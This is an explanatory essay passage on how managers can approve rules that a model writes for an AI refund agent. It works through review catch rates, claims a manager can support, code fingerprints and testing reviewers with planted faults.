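There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. A senior manager can delay a launch or pay for a better audit, and someone who may face a penalty has a reason to ask for evidence. An SEC (2016) press release describes the agency's first case against a chief executive over the certificate required by the Market Access Rule. The head of the broker Wilson-Davis had signed it without being familiar with the rule, without knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, and without making reasonable inquiries about the annual review. He could have avoided all three failures without programming skills.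 He agreed to pay $25,000.

Severe consequences can also discourage honest reporting. Panko cites research on companies that reported serious weaknesses in their financial controls in 2004. In more than 60% of cases, the chief financial officer was gone within three months. Some may have deserved to go, but a manager who expects the same treatment has a reason not to look for problems.

Who signs also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers have the authority to object without harming their careers, and that responsibility be traceable to someone who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A junior compliance officer who receives the rules the evening before a launch probably meets neither condition.

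### What an approval is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 rules and 20% of them are defective. The 20% is an assumption, but it lies between the shares of structurally defective proposals that Yu and colleagues found for their retail and airline policies. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 63% of the defective rules, the average detection rate for spreadsheet errors, and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

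| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 126 | 80 | 206 |
| Approved | 74 | 720 | 794 |

Of the 794 approved rules, 74 (about 9.3%) are defective. The review has cut the share of defective rules by slightly more than half. If a company puts 20 approved rules into service and the defects are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 14%.

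In general, if *d* is the share of rules that are defective, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound rules that the reviewer rejects, the defective share of the approved rules is

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Defective before review | Catch rate | Sound rules rejected | Defective after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
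| 20% | 63% | 10% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 63% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 63% | 10% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 0% | 19.2% |

The 83% in the second row is the share of errors that Panko's groups of three reported, although three people would probably also wrongly reject more rules. At the last row's catch rate of one in twenty, roughly what managers seemed to achieve in access reviews, a review would be almost worthless.

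A better generator can help more than a better reviewer. Reducing the defect rate from 20% to 5% before review lowers the rate after review to 2.1%, whereas raising the reviewer's catch rate to 83% lowers it only to 4.5%. A manager should therefore ask how many defects earlier audits found in the same generator's rules, as well as who reviewed the new ones.

The calculation leaves out clauses that have no rule. It also treats all defects as equally serious, although one false allow on large refunds could cost more than dozens of unnecessary confirmation requests.

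### Statements a manager can support

A manager can't honestly certify that the code implements the policy just because nobody found an error. But the audit can provide good evidence for narrower statements, such as these for a shop's refund rules (an illustration):

| Statement | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The audit used the current policy, and its owner has settled the unclear clauses | The dated policy and the owner's written answers | Whether the code follows those answers |
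| Version 14 gives the expected verdict in all 400 cases | Verdicts that the expert wrote beforehand, and the software's results | Every other case |
| Each clause has a matching rule or a reason for having none | The list made by a second expert | Whether each rule is right |
| A qualified programmer who didn't build the system checked the data fields and looked for ways around the guard | The programmer's signed report | What the programmer missed |
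| Staff can stop the agent within five minutes | The record of a drill | Harm done before they stop it |

A non-programmer can check the evidence for each of these statements. The manager can't personally assess enough evidence to sign "the code implements the policy", "the agent cannot pay a forbidden refund" or "we have found every omission". The programmer should be careful with these claims too, because even a mathematical proof can't show that the specification is right.

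The approval should also identify exactly which code it covers. Software can calculate a fingerprint, a short string of letters and numbers that changes if anyone alters one character of the code. The manager can keep the approved version's fingerprint and compare it with each server's, without reading any code. This check would have exposed Knight's eighth server. It doesn't cover changes to the data or settings the rules rely on unless the company fingerprints those too.

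A signed approval might then read:

> I approve version 14 of the refund rules for use until 31 March. All 400 of the expert's cases gave the expected verdict. The attached report by an independent programmer covers the data fields and other routes to the payment system. No rule covers orders without a recorded payment method, so staff will handle those refunds. Any change to the rules or the agent's tools requires a new approval.

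Sometimes the law requires more than this. The SEC found that certifying "processes" was not the same as certifying that Knight's controls complied with the rule, so a broker's chief executive can't substitute a list of completed checks for the required certificate. But the rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not perfect. A chief executive can reasonably judge that from evidence like that in the table, provided somebody has also looked for missing controls.

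### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. A company can collect such evidence about its own reviewers by planting errors for them to find, as researchers did in the spreadsheet experiments.

Suppose a programmer takes a set of rules for 60 clauses and makes a copy with 20 faults of the kinds that models produce. The programmer drops a qualifier, reverses a condition or changes an amount in 15 of the rules, and deletes the rules for another five clauses. The reviewer then audits the copy with the usual procedure, time and help, without knowing how many faults it contains.

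The company should count missed faults and wrongly rejected rules separately, and break down the missed faults by type. If the reviewer finds 12 of the 15 altered rules but only one of the five omissions, the overall catch rate of 65% hides how poorly the reviewer detects omissions. The company could have another expert look for omissions and then test the new arrangement.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer finds 13 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 41% to 85%. If the reviewer finds 65 of 100, the interval narrows to about 55% to 74%. Even a reviewer who found all 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate as low as 86%. A company with few reviewers can combine the results of several audits if the procedure stays the same.

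Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the reviewer who found 65% of the planted faults also found six real ones, the rules probably contained about nine real faults (6 ÷ 0.65), and about three remain. This assumes the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Programmers may plant faults that are too obvious, so it's better to reuse faults from the company's earlier audits.

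People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the company could tell reviewers that some audits will contain planted faults without saying which. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in overseers' training, so the company should show reviewers afterwards which faults they missed. The copy with planted faults must never reach the live system, and the company can easily ensure this by comparing fingerprints before launch.

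The company should decide what score it needs before it sees the results. Suppose it wants no more than 5% of approved rules to be defective. If 20% are defective before the review and the reviewer rejects 10% of the sound ones, the formula requires a catch rate of about 81%. A reviewer who catches 65% falls well short, so the manager would need fewer defects from the generator or more help with the review before relying on that reviewer's approval.
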